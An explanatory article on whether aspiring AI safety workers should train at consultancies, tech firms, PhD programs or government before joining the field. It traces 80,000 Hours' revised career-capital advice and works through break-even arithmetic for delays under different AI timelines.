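# Whether to Build Skills at Outside Employers Before Joining an AI Safety Organization

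## The advice and how 80,000 Hours has revised it

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence through technical research, policy, and the organizations that support both. Suppose a graduate who hopes to work in the field has an offer from a technology company or a consulting firm. She can accept, learn under experienced managers for a few years, and then apply to AI safety organizations. Or she can decline and look for a job in the field now, quite possibly a junior one with little supervision. By accepting, she would give up some years of direct work, meaning work whose output itself helps with the problem, but by declining she may miss out on the training.

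The best-known advice on this choice comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that Benjamin Todd and others founded in Oxford in 2011 to study careers and advise people who want to do good with theirs. It is named for the number of working hours in a typical career. It developed alongside effective altruism, the movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, and much of the debate about its advice has taken place on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. Older contributions tend to discuss nonprofits or "EA organizations", where most of the staff identify with effective altruism. Only some AI safety organizations fit that description, so the older advice applies only in part.

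The advice centers on career capital, which is anything a person builds up that lets them do more good later. *Career capital*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide, lists five components: skills and knowledge; connections; credentials, including reputation and past achievements as well as degrees; character, meaning traits such as honesty and judgment, which colleagues and incentives can improve or worsen; and runway, the time a person could live comfortably with no income. General career capital, such as a consulting credential, is useful in many fields, while targeted career capital, such as knowledge of AI policy, is useful mainly in one. Since 2014, 80,000 Hours has changed its view of which kind people should seek and where they should get it. It has based its views mostly on what its advisers saw happen to the people they advised.

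### The early guide

80,000 Hours first published its chapter on career capital in October 2014. In *80,000 Hours*, the book version of its guide, Todd (2016) began that chapter with Kate, a pseudonym for a woman who went to work at a nonprofit straight from university. She soon found she could rise no further and went back to the corporate sector for several years. Todd concluded that she would have ended up ahead if she had started there. Leaders of effective nonprofits had told him that people usually advance faster in companies because the training is better, and that they hired from companies themselves.

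Todd advised young readers who had to choose between impact and career capital to lean toward career capital, and to make it flexible, meaning general. He recommended learning marketing or management, which almost every organization needs, rather than gaining expertise in Kenyan microfinance. He reasoned that jobs appear and vanish, that people's interests change more than they expect, and that the most pressing problem in twenty years might be one nobody has heard of yet. The last reason is much weaker for a graduate who has already settled on AI safety.

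Todd recommended technology companies, management consultancies, the four big accounting firms and small, fast-growing companies, among other employers. His example was Rob Mather, who worked in sales and consulting before founding the Against Malaria Foundation. Todd qualified this advice in the chapter, though many readers came away with a simpler message. He recommended consulting mainly to people who were really uncertain about their direction, and thought that anyone with a clearer aim could probably find something better. He also included a few top nonprofits on the same list.

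### Second thoughts, 2017 to 2023

80,000 Hours acknowledged in its December 2017 annual review that some of its most engaged readers were concentrating on consulting, software engineering and technology startups, which its staff thought were rarely the best early jobs for someone focused on the problems they ranked highest. The admission is still listed in *Our mistakes*, the organization's public list of errors. The staff thought such a person should usually enter the field directly, or perhaps go to graduate school. 80,000 Hours blamed its own emphasis on flexibility and a web page that had ranked consulting and technology entrepreneurship as the top careers. It also argued for entering sooner because, in some of the fields it recommended, a committed worker today seemed much more valuable than the same worker some years later, and the gap seemed to be growing.

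80,000 Hours was then slow to act. It planned to publish a clarification in January 2018 and rewrite the chapter later that year. By the end of 2018, the staff had drafted two major articles but published neither, and the old chapter still misrepresented their views. A critic on the EA Forum pointed this out, and 80,000 Hours agreed. It put a warning at the top of the chapter, a year later than it thought it should have. At the time, it had the equivalent of two full-time people working on content, one of whom was mostly busy with the podcast.

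80,000 Hours gave its full explanation in 2019, in *Before committing to management consulting, consider directly entering priority paths, policy, startups*, also by Todd. He wrote that promoting prestigious corporate jobs was probably a mistake, and traced it to the memorable idea that a consultant might do more good than a nonprofit worker. He had tried to qualify this idea as early as 2015 but found it very hard to dislodge. He also conceded that the career guide had changed too slowly, since the staff knew many of the objections in 2017. The organization's older review of the profession, *Management consulting (for skill-building & earning to give)*, now opens with a note that it makes consulting sound better than it is for many people.

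Todd gave several reasons for the change. The jobs that 80,000 Hours most wanted to fill had become specialized posts in policy and research, and consulting teaches few of the skills they require. 80,000 Hours had also become less enthusiastic about earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, so it had less reason to keep lucrative options open. Flexibility seemed less valuable now that the staff were surer which problems mattered and had noticed that other options, such as an economics degree, also leave good fallbacks. After watching more people's careers, they also found that corporate jobs had helped people advance less quickly than expected. When Todd compared consulting with nonprofit work, consulting was clearly better only for building savings.

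He put the chance at 65 percent or more that someone with an offer from a top consulting firm could find a better option by searching more widely. This figure is an adviser's estimate and is not based on a count of cases. He thought consulting might be the best choice about one time in ten for people able to get in, and that it was more attractive for practical types heading into operations or government, for Europeans with fewer good startups to join, and for people working on global health. He also said the organization had recently become less sure how urgent it was to start making a difference.

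Not everyone in AI safety drew the same lesson. In the same year, the researcher Richard Ngo made a case for outside jobs in *The career and the community* (2019).

In the 2020 EA Survey, a poll of the movement's members, about twice as many people put career capital first as put immediate impact first, according to Adekoya, Tan and B. in an EA Forum critique of the idea of career capital. The survey covered every cause, and people building career capital might have been doing so in graduate school or even at an EA organization, so the ratio doesn't show support for outside employers. It is also six years old. Adekoya and colleagues also cite Todd's guess that the movement was using only 1 to 2 percent of the present value of its members' labor. Todd thought this might justify a small shift toward immediate impact, though he called the question really complicated.

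80,000 Hours did not properly replace the old chapter until 2021, when it published *Career capital*, also by Todd. He now considered consulting a good option but "rarely the most direct route" into the work the organization prized. He thought specializing was usually worth the risk, especially for people who kept a fallback, and that the natural first step toward a top job was often also the best training for it.

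Todd also considered a case very close to the graduate's, in which someone who could start as an AI safety engineer today wonders whether to do a doctorate first, in the hope of a research post with more impact. The doctorate would mean giving up the early work and delaying the rest, and Todd expected work done later to do less good. It also brings a risk of value drift, the gradual loss of the motives a person started with. Based on informal polls, he thought the yearly risk of giving up might be quite high. The engineer would also build career capital on the job, so only the extra capital from the doctorate counts in its favor. But the right training can raise a person's impact a great deal, and Todd left open whether the doctorate would be the better choice.

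By 2023 the slogan was "get good at something useful." *What you should know about our updated career guide* (2023) explained that chasing transferable career capital could lead people to neglect experience they would need later, such as time in an AI lab. 80,000 Hours now told readers to pick a valuable skill that suited them, find somewhere to practice it, and make concrete backup plans instead of relying on general transferability. The same revision added character to the components of career capital, partly because the staff had grown more worried about people doing harm in their careers.

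### The 2026 guide

The current chapter, which Todd published on May 12, 2026, still starts with Kate, but now Kate herself thinks she would have been ahead had she gone to a company first. Leaders in the nonprofit sector still often recommend training elsewhere. But a few lines later Todd warns of the opposite error, spending years collecting credentials when one could have done something meaningful much sooner. He organizes the chapter around three mistakes.

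The first is failing to invest in yourself. Todd's argument is that people become far more productive with time, so a job that teaches little costs more than the years spent in it, because it also delays the peak. In a large American study, average earnings rose by about 127 percent between ages 25 and 55. Researchers and artists at their peak produce several times as many important works a year as they did at 25. Software founders are 40 on average when they start their companies, and across industries a founder of 50 is about twice as likely to sell or list the company successfully as one of 30. For particular fields Todd gives rough peak ages, nearly all of them already in the 2016 book:

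| Field | Age of peak output | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical physics, lyric poetry, pure mathematics | Around 30 | Yearly output of notable work |
| Psychology, chemistry | Around 40 | For chemistry, average age at Nobel-winning work |
| Novel writing, history, philosophy, medicine | Around 50 | Yearly output of notable work |
| Business | 55 | Average age of chief executives of S&P 500 companies |
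| Politics | 55 | Average age of first-term US presidents |

The last two rows give the ages at which people hold a post, not the ages at which they do their best work. Adekoya and colleagues raised a similar objection to the earnings figures when 80,000 Hours used them in its earlier article, arguing that pay may rise with age because of social hierarchy and precedent as much as ability. They added that physicists who won the Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2008 did the winning work at 37 on average, and that an unusual opportunity can let a young person achieve a lot. The objection about pay doesn't apply to the data on creative output, which do suggest that people improve. In a footnote, though, Todd grants that a newcomer can reach the front of a new field faster because there is less expertise to acquire, and AI safety is a young field.

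A larger limitation is that these figures show people improving over decades of work, but not whether the graduate would improve faster at a consultancy than at an AI safety organization. Todd's evidence on that question comes from Kate, the nonprofit leaders and his own advisees.

The second mistake Todd describes is not finding out what will advance you most efficiently. He tells readers to ask people a few steps ahead of them in the field what would help most over the next year. The answer is usually something very close to the work itself, and he cites Daniel Ziegler, who reached OpenAI's safety team after a short course of self-study. Rashida Polk, a nurse for eight years, entered technology policy through a fellowship and was working on congressional hearings in under two years, without a second degree. Lauren Kuhns, by contrast, finished a psychology doctorate she didn't enjoy and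 found it little help in getting the jobs she wanted. Todd suggests that people drawn to a famous employer ask whether they would still want the job if they could never tell anyone they'd had it. The three cases were chosen to illustrate advice, so they can't show how often the direct attempt fails.

The third is waiting too long to have an impact, which Todd illustrates with an example that closely matches the graduate's dilemma. One person works at a nonprofit for two years. Another works at Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, for two years and then moves to a nonprofit. The detour makes sense, he writes, only if it leads to a significantly more senior nonprofit role. Otherwise the second person has given up two years of impact for nothing. That role has to be compared with the first person's position after the same two years, since they have been learning about the problem and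 meeting others who work on it.

If Deloitte would teach more, Todd asks how much more, and how long the person has to use it. This time horizon is the number of years in which someone expects their work to matter to the problem. A 22-year-old normally has decades, and skills tend to grow fastest early on, both of which favor training. Someone who expects AI to change everything within five years has a much shorter horizon and should need a stronger reason to delay, although by Todd's rough arithmetic a year that makes them 30 percent more productive can still be worthwhile. He also thinks the most consequential moments may come when companies deploy advanced systems or governments sign key treaties, which is a reason to be well placed by then. Because such systems might not arrive soon, longer horizons still deserve some weight. If the two jobs would build about the same career capital,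 he recommends the one with impact.

So the advice now depends on the person and the offer. For a graduate choosing between a well-run AI safety team and a generic corporate post, it fairly clearly favors the safety team. It may favor the corporate post if that job comes with an excellent mentor and the safety job comes with none. The Deloitte test doesn't apply to someone with no offer in the field, because they have no safety job to delay taking.

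Todd keeps the same balance in a companion chapter, 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?*. He sees some value in consulting, finance and law, having worked with many people who learned a lot there and later moved to something more meaningful. But he thinks there are often faster routes, and that AI could soon do much of the junior work at such firms. He suggests small, growing organizations, policy fellowships, carefully chosen graduate study, short intensive courses, any field where a person might excel, and direct work. He says that if he had known about career capital when he graduated, he would probably have thought investing was better training than founding 80,000 Hours, but he now believes founding it taught him more. In the chapter's closing exercises, he lists large technology, finance and consulting organizations last but still tells readers to consider them.

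## What outside employers teach and whether it transfers

Richard Ngo, who was working in AI safety at the time, made a broader case for outside employers, not just consulting firms, in *The career and the community*, posted to the EA Forum in March 2019. He thought most people in effective altruism should spend their first few years, and possibly longer, building career capital, and that new graduates overrated jobs at EA organizations. He warned that many of his claims were unsubstantiated, and he marked the assumptions he hadn't defended.

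Ngo's argument rests mainly on three claims. First, he thought the most important skills transfer: leading one team prepares a person to lead most others, and a doctorate matters more for learning how to do good research than for expertise in its topic. Second, he thought the work people do in their first few years is generally worth much less than what they can do later. Third, he believed that almost all the best mentors for most skills are outside effective altruism. His examples were a professor who cares about supervising well, for a researcher, and a startup led by a successful serial entrepreneur, for someone going into operations (running an organization's systems).

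Ngo guessed that a new graduate typically takes six months to two years to become a net benefit to an employer, because they cost money and take up a supervisor's time. He called this guess "very uninformed." If it is about right, a graduate who trains elsewhere gets through that period at the outside employer's expense. Ngo also thought, though he was very unsure, that the same person might be more than ten times as valuable in a direct job once trained as they would have been straight from university. But as with Todd's Deloitte example, the fair comparison is with the same person after as many years at an EA organization.

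Ngo granted that people at an EA organization learn the skills their field needs, and find out sooner if they have misjudged which skills matter. He also took the risk of value drift seriously. He gave less weight to the contacts people make there, because he thought the value of contacts drops once a person can reach most of the movement through a mutual acquaintance.

### Targeted or broad career capital

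Michelle Hutchinson, who worked at 80,000 Hours, replied two days later. She agreed that people should plan over decades and that most of the best jobs are outside EA organizations, but she thought Ngo was too favorable to general career capital. Someone who can get a job at McKinsey can often get one at a good think tank, which is nearly as prestigious. They would also learn there whether policy suits them and meet people they will need later. She suggested asking which job would leave a person further along in their chosen field after five or ten years. In her organization's experience, targeted career capital wins that comparison more often than general career capital.

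Ngo and Hutchinson disagreed about what to learn from Jason Matheny, who founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Ngo had used him to show that networks and credentials matter as much as skills. Hutchinson pointed out that Matheny had built his network and credentials in national security and intelligence. She thought that if he had spent those years in consulting or corporate law, he would have been just as impressive on paper but couldn't have founded the center.

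Ngo answered that he was defending breadth and had mentioned consulting only as an example. He put consulting at one extreme and going straight to an EA organization at the other, and thought a top think tank was a great first step. But few such jobs exist, and new graduates rarely get them. His main worry was that the movement had trained people too narrowly for whatever jobs it favored at the time. Politics was a recommended career in 2019 but not a few years earlier, and by 2019 people who might have entered it had gone elsewhere.

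Ngo's worry partly applies even to someone who has settled on AI safety, because priorities also change within the field. One contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of expert views on jobs that make AI more capable, gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers. Several years earlier it had been on the edge of AI safety, and many people now consider it a good long-term bet. A graduate with a solid grounding in machine learning could have moved into it fairly easily, while consulting experience would have helped much less. So the breadth that protects someone in AI safety is probably technical or political, and narrower than what Ngo had in mind.

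### An ordinary job after rejection

Many graduates never get to choose between two offers. Elliot Teperman's *Maybe let the non-EA world train you* (2024) is written for them and describes three ways that a search for an EA job goes wrong. Some people apply for months, reach the final rounds and get nothing. Others get a job at a young organization with inexperienced managers and no proper onboarding, where a change in funding can end the job without warning. A third group lives from one small grant to the next. Teperman thought this third pattern was new, because in 2017 lack of money would have pushed a rejected applicant into an ordinary job, but by 2024 a three-month grant and some contract work could keep that person going indefinitely. Funders may be right to make these grants, since a few recipients will turn out to be exceptional, but the rest can go years without much professional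 growth.

Teperman saw four benefits in an ordinary job. Responsibility grows in steps, from formatting slides to running a project with several people. Employees learn how a functioning organization works, they don't have to worry about whether their job will exist next quarter, and with luck they get feedback from a manager who cares about their development.

In 2018 and 2019, after about two and a half years of piecemeal research and data work, Teperman reached a probation period at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and a three-week trial at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Neither hired him. He blamed poor choices he made because he didn't understand what his managers wanted. He then took a junior post at a nonprofit connected with animal advocacy, where his manager was unengaged and the career capital was, by his own account, not great. But over three years there he learned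 to plan projects, run meetings, delegate and hire. He then received several job offers, including from EA Australia and Farmed Animal Funders, and a profile on the effective altruism movement's website lists him as working for both.

His advice is milder than the title suggests. He tells graduates to keep applying for ambitious jobs, including at EA organizations, and to treat an ordinary job as a good fallback. Nothing in his story supports turning down a good safety job. His own success came in animal advocacy and community work, where being able to run a project probably matters more than it would in technical AI research. One commenter hires for AI safety roles that involve more contact with outside partners than research. This commenter had interviewed people because of their logistics experience, even though they were apologizing for it.

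### Comparing the employers

Advisers and former employees describe the main kinds of outside employer roughly as follows:

| Employer | Mentorship | Relevant skills | Credential | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Large training programs, but few chances to manage early | Communication, problem-solving, analysis of big organizations | Strong in general, weaker in AI research and policy | High |
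| Technology company or startup | Varies by team; startups may give responsibility sooner | Engineering, operations, security, sometimes AI itself | Strong if the company or the work is notable | High at big firms, uncertain at startups |
| PhD program | Depends heavily on the advisor | Generating and testing research ideas | Essential for professors, often optional in industry | Low |
| Government | Very uneven | How policy gets made, sometimes early management | Useful for think tanks and lobbying | Modest, especially at senior levels |

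Consulting is the most closely examined case. In a 2019 article, Todd compared working at a top strategy firm with working at a good nonprofit focused on a pressing problem. Consultants mostly meet other consultants and people in the industries they work on. Some he knew had learned a lot about IT systems at Japanese banks, merger law or sewage companies. Consultants rarely manage anyone in their first few years, while junior nonprofit staff often soon manage volunteers or freelancers.

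Todd's point about operations most weakens Ngo's claim that skills transfer. Analysts at consultancies learn to improve the systems of very large organizations, but most of the organizations 80,000 Hours recommended had fewer than 50 staff and needed someone to set those systems up. Consultancies do spend far more on training and have had longer to get it right, and a nonprofit with poor managers can't match them. A consultancy's name on a résumé is a good signal of ability, but Todd thought anyone who could get the offer could usually prove their ability in other ways. Consulting's one clear advantage was savings, and even there people often saved less than they'd hoped because their colleagues spent so freely.

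Todd had chosen a good nonprofit for this comparison, and he still believed that prestigious corporate jobs were often better than typical nonprofit jobs. His 65 percent estimate assumes that someone with a consulting offer will also search widely. That can be difficult because consultancies make offers around September, while most other employers and graduate schools decide between December and February. A student may have to answer the firm before hearing from anyone else.

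Lewis Bollard, a program officer at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy when Todd wrote, had spent a year at the consultancy Bain. He told 80,000 Hours that he took the job as something of a cop-out, since he wasn't yet ready to work full-time on animal advocacy and had graduated into a bad economy. He thought he had learned a lot about particular industries but gained few useful skills, though he said consulting could teach useful things to someone who wanted to manage a nonprofit.

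Startups get better reviews. Before joining Open Philanthropy, Eli Rose spent three years at an early-stage startup that pushed Rose to work hard and take on a lot of responsibility. In *Eli Rose's Quick takes*, Rose expects to have been much worse at the later job, and less likely to get it, without that experience, but adds that this doesn't happen to everyone at every startup. Todd also preferred working at a promising startup, or on AI or information security at a large technology company, to consulting, because the skills are more concrete and closer to what the field needs.

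For research, the strongest case for an outside employer is for a university. Adam Gleave, who finished a doctorate in AI at Berkeley in 2022, made this case in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024). He was writing about research leads, who come up with their own research directions and decide how to respond to the results. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell at once that it's a dead end. A student who brings an idea to a good advisor every week therefore gets far more practice judging ideas than one who waits for each project to finish. Gleave thought companies and safety nonprofits offer less of this practice, because they often set the research agenda in advance, and many of the nonprofits' researchers were too junior to be good mentors.

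He didn't recommend a PhD for most people in AI safety. Someone who wants to be excellent at running experiments will learn faster as an engineer on a great team, and he expected a job at a top safety nonprofit to be better than a doctorate in a weak department where nobody works on safety. He also conceded that doctoral training teaches people very little about judging whether a result matters for safety, which they have to learn from workshops, internships and colleagues in the field.

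*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who quit an AI safety doctorate in Germany, describes almost the opposite experience. Students there often worked alone, met perhaps once a week with a supervisor who might not know their area, and waited months to learn whether a project had worked. They also lacked the computing power for many experiments on leading models. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Gleave's argument about feedback mostly compares a doctorate with independent research, where there may be no mentor at all, while the critic compares it with a job on a team. Both think the mentor matters more than the type of institution, and the critic agrees that a doctorate can build good judgment about ideas, though that leaves open whether it takes too long.

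Commenters on Teperman's post disagreed about working in government. One thought many more junior people should consider it, because staff can have a surprising amount of influence over policy and the experience is useful in think tanks. Another, who had worked for a Canadian politician and at the country's National Research Council, said government is where capable people lose their ambition. A third praised the British civil service, which pays less than the private sector at senior levels but makes up for it with training, feedback and early chances to manage. They more or less agreed that government jobs vary a lot, so a graduate would do better to ask about the particular department and manager.

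### Why success stories don't settle the question

Teperman and Rose both did well after their outside jobs and credit those jobs, but neither could observe what would have happened without them. Suppose 100 graduates take outside jobs and 20 later do well in AI safety, while most of the others never apply. EA Forum readers will hear from some of the 20. Readers would hear the same stories whether 10 or 40 of the 100 would have done well by starting in the field, so they can't tell from the stories whether the outside jobs helped.

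It is especially hard to tell how much selective employers teach, because a firm that hires only very able people will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Gleave said most people he had seen do doctorates under flawed advisors became fine researchers, but he thought the admissions process might account for a lot of that. Time also makes an employer's effect harder to isolate. Teperman was three years older when the offers came, and he might have learned to run a meeting at almost any decently managed employer, including an EA organization.

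Stories of disappointment have the same weakness. Bollard can't know how he would have fared without his year at Bain. Reports may also be skewed toward disappointment. One commenter on government jobs noticed that people with real influence have reasons to keep quiet about it, while people with pointless jobs are free to complain.

80,000 Hours came closer to a comparison when it reviewed the people it had advised over about seven years. Todd reported that most of those who took prestigious corporate jobs and then returned to direct work hadn't gained obviously more useful skills or moved ahead of where they would otherwise have been. Some who had focused on impact throughout had raised millions of dollars for charity or founded new fields. He concluded only that the corporate group had no clear advantage, not that it was worse off.

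This is better evidence than a single story, but the groups differed from the start. The people who could start directly may have been more committed or better connected, and Todd noted that many of the others had little choice because fewer direct jobs existed then. He also compared the typical member of the corporate group with the stars of the direct group, which makes direct work look better, and left out people who never came back, which makes the corporate jobs look better. A convincing study would follow graduates who held both kinds of offer, count the ones who left for good, and compare everyone after the same number of years, but nobody in this debate cites one.

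### Training at a frontier AI company

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, may offer the most relevant training of any outside employer. A job on one of their safety teams is already direct work, so the concern is with their other jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) ranks these companies among the best places to gain career capital in AI. It also warns that most jobs there, including marketing and fundraising, mainly speed up the development of dangerous systems and leave less time to make them safe. It advises readers to avoid such jobs unless they really trust the company's leadership.

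Before writing the review, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed about the question, and *Anonymous advice* contains answers from the 11 who replied. One thought that early-career people should usually take such a job if it suited them, because what they learned would probably do more good than their junior work did harm. Another thought that the harm of speeding up AI that nobody knows how to control outweighs every benefit of being an insider. A third favored taking the job to learn, but only for people who keep reading about AI risk and stay friends with people who worry about it.

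Much of this depends on how harmful it is to bring advanced AI slightly closer. The first expert said their advice would probably change if they were highly confident that doing so was extremely harmful. A junior engineer does little to speed up AI development, for much the same reason that a junior hire at a safety organization does little to improve safety. But the engineer's contribution grows with each promotion, and the same expert warned about people who keep getting promoted and never get around to safety work. High pay makes leaving harder. Some employers, such as governments and independent evaluators, may also hesitate to hire a candidate who still owns shares in their former employer.

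Someone who mainly wants the training can avoid much of this. 80,000 Hours suggests working at AI companies that build products without advancing the most capable models, where people can still learn machine learning. Even one of the harshest of the 11 experts would accept a job at a company that stays away from the frontier, as long as it does not share its research.

### Whether the entry-level jobs are still there

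This advice assumes that a graduate can get the outside job, which has become harder in some occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment using payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen about 11 percent since November 2022 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grown about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81). The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs.

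The researchers don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. But the gap persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. The researchers don't report separate figures for the kinds of consultancies and startups discussed here, or for AI safety organizations, where junior jobs might also have become scarcer.

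*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the paper, reports that employment has fallen among young people in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on what people learn through practice and mentorship. If that continues, the experience that Ngo and Teperman recommend may become more valuable just as fewer employers are willing to provide it. A graduate with a good outside offer would then have more reason to take it seriously, but turning down a safety job before finding a training job would be riskier than it was in 2019.

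## How AI timelines change the value of a delay

A graduate who finds a good training job still needs enough time afterwards to use what she learns. How much time she has depends partly on how soon AI can do most human work or automate AI research. Estimates of when this will happen are called AI timelines. The career capital chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide gives a numerical example of the tradeoff, and a little algebra extends it to other cases.

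### The break-even boost

Suppose the graduate expects her work to matter for five more years. If she starts direct work now and produces one unit a year, she will produce 5 units. If she trains for a year, produces nothing in the meantime, and is then 30 percent more productive for the other four years, she will produce 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 units, slightly more than if she had started right away.

Let T be her time horizon in years, d the length of the delay, and b the boost to her yearly output. Starting now yields T units, and training first yields (T − d)(1 + b). The two are equal when

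b = d / (T − d)

The break-even boost is the smallest rise in yearly output that makes the delay worthwhile. It equals the years she gives up divided by the years she has left afterward.

| Time horizon (years) | Delay (years) | Years left afterwards | Break-even boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 200% |
| 30 | 2 | 28 | About 7% |

Almost any decent training is worth two years to someone with 30 years of work ahead of her. If she has only three years, training leaves her one, and she would have to be three times as productive in that year to make up for the delay.

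By the formula, someone who spends a year becoming 20 percent more productive needs five working years to make up for the lost one, so she needs a horizon of at least six years to break even. Todd's estimate in a May 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* was slightly too generous to training. He said that such a year recovers the lost time in roughly four or five years, and so makes sense even on a five-year horizon.

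As in Todd's Deloitte example, the consultancy's boost counts only to the extent that it exceeds what she would have gained from direct work. Suppose two years at a consultancy would make her 60 percent more productive than she is today, and two years at an AI safety organization would make her 40 percent more productive. The consultancy would then leave her only 14 percent more productive than direct work would (1.6 divided by 1.4). That is enough to make up for the delay on a 30-year horizon but far too little on a five-year one. If she then spends another six months finding a post in the field, d is 2.5, and on a five-year horizon her output would have to double.

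The formula, however, gives every year of direct work equal weight, even though the years she skips are her most junior ones. If Ngo's guess about how long new graduates take to become useful is right, she gives up less by skipping those years than the table implies.

### Whether a PhD takes too long

A doctorate is the longest delay that people in AI safety commonly consider. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* puts it at three to seven years, depending on the country, and recommends direct work to people who mainly want skills or credibility. On a ten-year horizon, a person who did nothing useful during a five-year doctorate would have to double their later output to match the output of starting work immediately.

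Lawsen (2023) argues in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* that this last assumption is often wrong. Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, thought a PhD was usually more like an entry-level research job than extra years of school, and cited a paper that Collin Burns wrote in the second year of a doctorate. If a student does half as much useful research during a five-year PhD as they would have done in a job, they lose only two and a half years of work, and the break-even boost on a ten-year horizon falls from 100 percent to 50. Some research jobs also require a PhD, so a person who skips it can't start that career earlier and has to choose a different one.

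Lawsen also warned against treating a median forecast as a deadline. Forecasters on the website Metaculus then had a median of July 2027 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks. But they gave a 41 percent chance that it would come after January 2029, about six years ahead, and a 9 percent chance that it had already arrived. Excluding that 9 percent, if work after AGI is worthless, a six-year delay preserves 41/91, or 45 percent, of a career's value. To make up for the delay, the person would need to become a bit more than twice as effective, which is a lot but not absurd. Lawsen trusted these forecasts very little and concluded that a person's suitability for a particular PhD matters much more than anyone's median.

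Tristan Cook, a commenter, agreed with much of this but not with the title. Cook argued that if timelines have shortened, fewer people should do PhDs, and only those especially well suited to them.

Their disagreement is partly about how short the horizon is. For a five-year doctorate with no useful output along the way, cutting the horizon from 25 years to 20 raises the break-even boost from 25 percent to 33 percent, which a good supervisor could easily outweigh. Cutting it from ten years to seven raises the boost from 100 percent to 250 percent. Todd said in the same discussion that a change in someone's median from 25 years to 20 shouldn't affect the decision much, but their probability of AGI within ten years could affect it a lot. Lawsen's title was therefore more defensible for someone with a long horizon than for someone who expects AGI within the decade.

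### When some years matter more than others

Nobody knows their horizon. Suppose the graduate thinks hers is equally likely to be three years or 30. Starting now gives her 16.5 useful years on average, while taking a two-year training job first leaves her 14.5. The break-even boost is 2/14.5, or about 14 percent. It is this low because the 30-year scenario contains most of her expected working years, even though it is no more likely than the three-year one.

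But a year of work may matter more if timelines are short. If each year in the short scenario counts ten times as much, starting now is worth 30 on average and training first is worth 19, so she would need a boost of about 58 percent to break even. In general, the break-even boost is the value she would have produced during the training divided by what she would have produced afterwards.

The boost may also fade as AI learns the same skill. In the guide's five-year example, suppose the boost is 30 percent in the first year after training, then 20, then 10, then nothing. She produces 1.3 + 1.2 + 1.1 + 1.0 = 4.6 units, less than the 5 she would have produced by starting at once. This is a greater concern for a graduate who spends the year learning routine programming than for one who spends it learning to manage people.

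Training is easier to justify when the big decisions come later. If only a tenth of the value of her next five years falls in the first two, she needs a boost of just 11 percent to make up for a two-year delay, instead of 67 percent. But if the decisions come in 18 months, she misses them, however good the training is.

An essay on the blog Multiplier shows how much these choices matter. It considers a two-year master's degree in public policy that starts in January 2027 and makes a person 40 percent more effective from graduation until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033 and no work counts after that, the degree ties with starting work immediately, because five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness equal seven years without the degree. If the probability of arrival is instead spread over many years, the degree is slightly better than starting work.

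Next, the essay weights each period by the importance of the decisions people will make in it, using rough estimates from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt: 15 percent before 2029, 25 percent in 2029–2032, 20 percent in 2033–2036 and 40 percent later. The student gives up 15 points and gains 40 percent of the 45 points for 2029–2036, or 18, so the degree is more clearly the better choice. Finally, the essay assumes that a person has three times as much influence before 2029 as in 2029–2036, and a third as much after 2036 as in those years. The student then gives up 44 points to gain about 17.

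The last two versions use the same degree and the same forecast of important decisions. They differ only in the assumed influence, which has little evidence behind it. The influence numbers come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and the essay acknowledges that they may be totally wrong.

### The case for urgency

In a comment on Lawsen's post on March 31, 2023, Todd gave several reasons for putting extra weight on short timelines, one of which was that some early work compounds. He thought the AI safety community was probably growing by at least 40 percent a year, and that if timelines were short, it would still be growing by 10 to 20 percent when the danger arrived. Someone who helps build the community a year earlier gives that growth another year to multiply their effort. He roughly estimated that a year of community building in 2023 could be worth three to ten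 times as much as a year of it a decade later.

Even the lower growth rates make a delay harder to justify. If each year's work is worth 15 percent more than the same work a year later, the break-even boost for a two-year delay on a ten-year horizon rises from 25 percent to about 48 percent.

Some research also has to happen in sequence, because one result determines what to try next. Todd argued that 100 people working for one year would achieve far less than ten people working for ten years. And if people can have more impact when timelines are short, they should act as though short timelines are more likely than they are. He suggested that if short, medium and long timelines seem equally likely, the best split of the community's effort might be something like 70, 15 and 15 percent. He offered the split only as an illustration and said the size of these effects was hard to estimate.

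How much this matters depends on the type of work. In a footnote to the 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours says that the efforts of movement builders and communicators compound, while for alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, the total work done before AGI matters most. On that view, the simple formula suits researchers fairly well and makes delay look too attractive for movement builders and communicators. But Todd's earlier point about sequence applies to research too, so researchers may also lose more by waiting than the formula implies.

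### Why short timelines may not deserve the extra weight

Lawsen answered that Todd had listed only the considerations that favor early work. He argued that people working just before AGI will have a much better picture of what it looks like, and that research leads may become more valuable as the field grows, if most newcomers are junior and need direction. He added that work done after AGI probably has some value too, and that a PhD mostly removes the junior years of a career, whereas Todd's argument about community building assumed that the same work would happen later. Todd agreed that he should have mentioned the reasons later work might be worth more.

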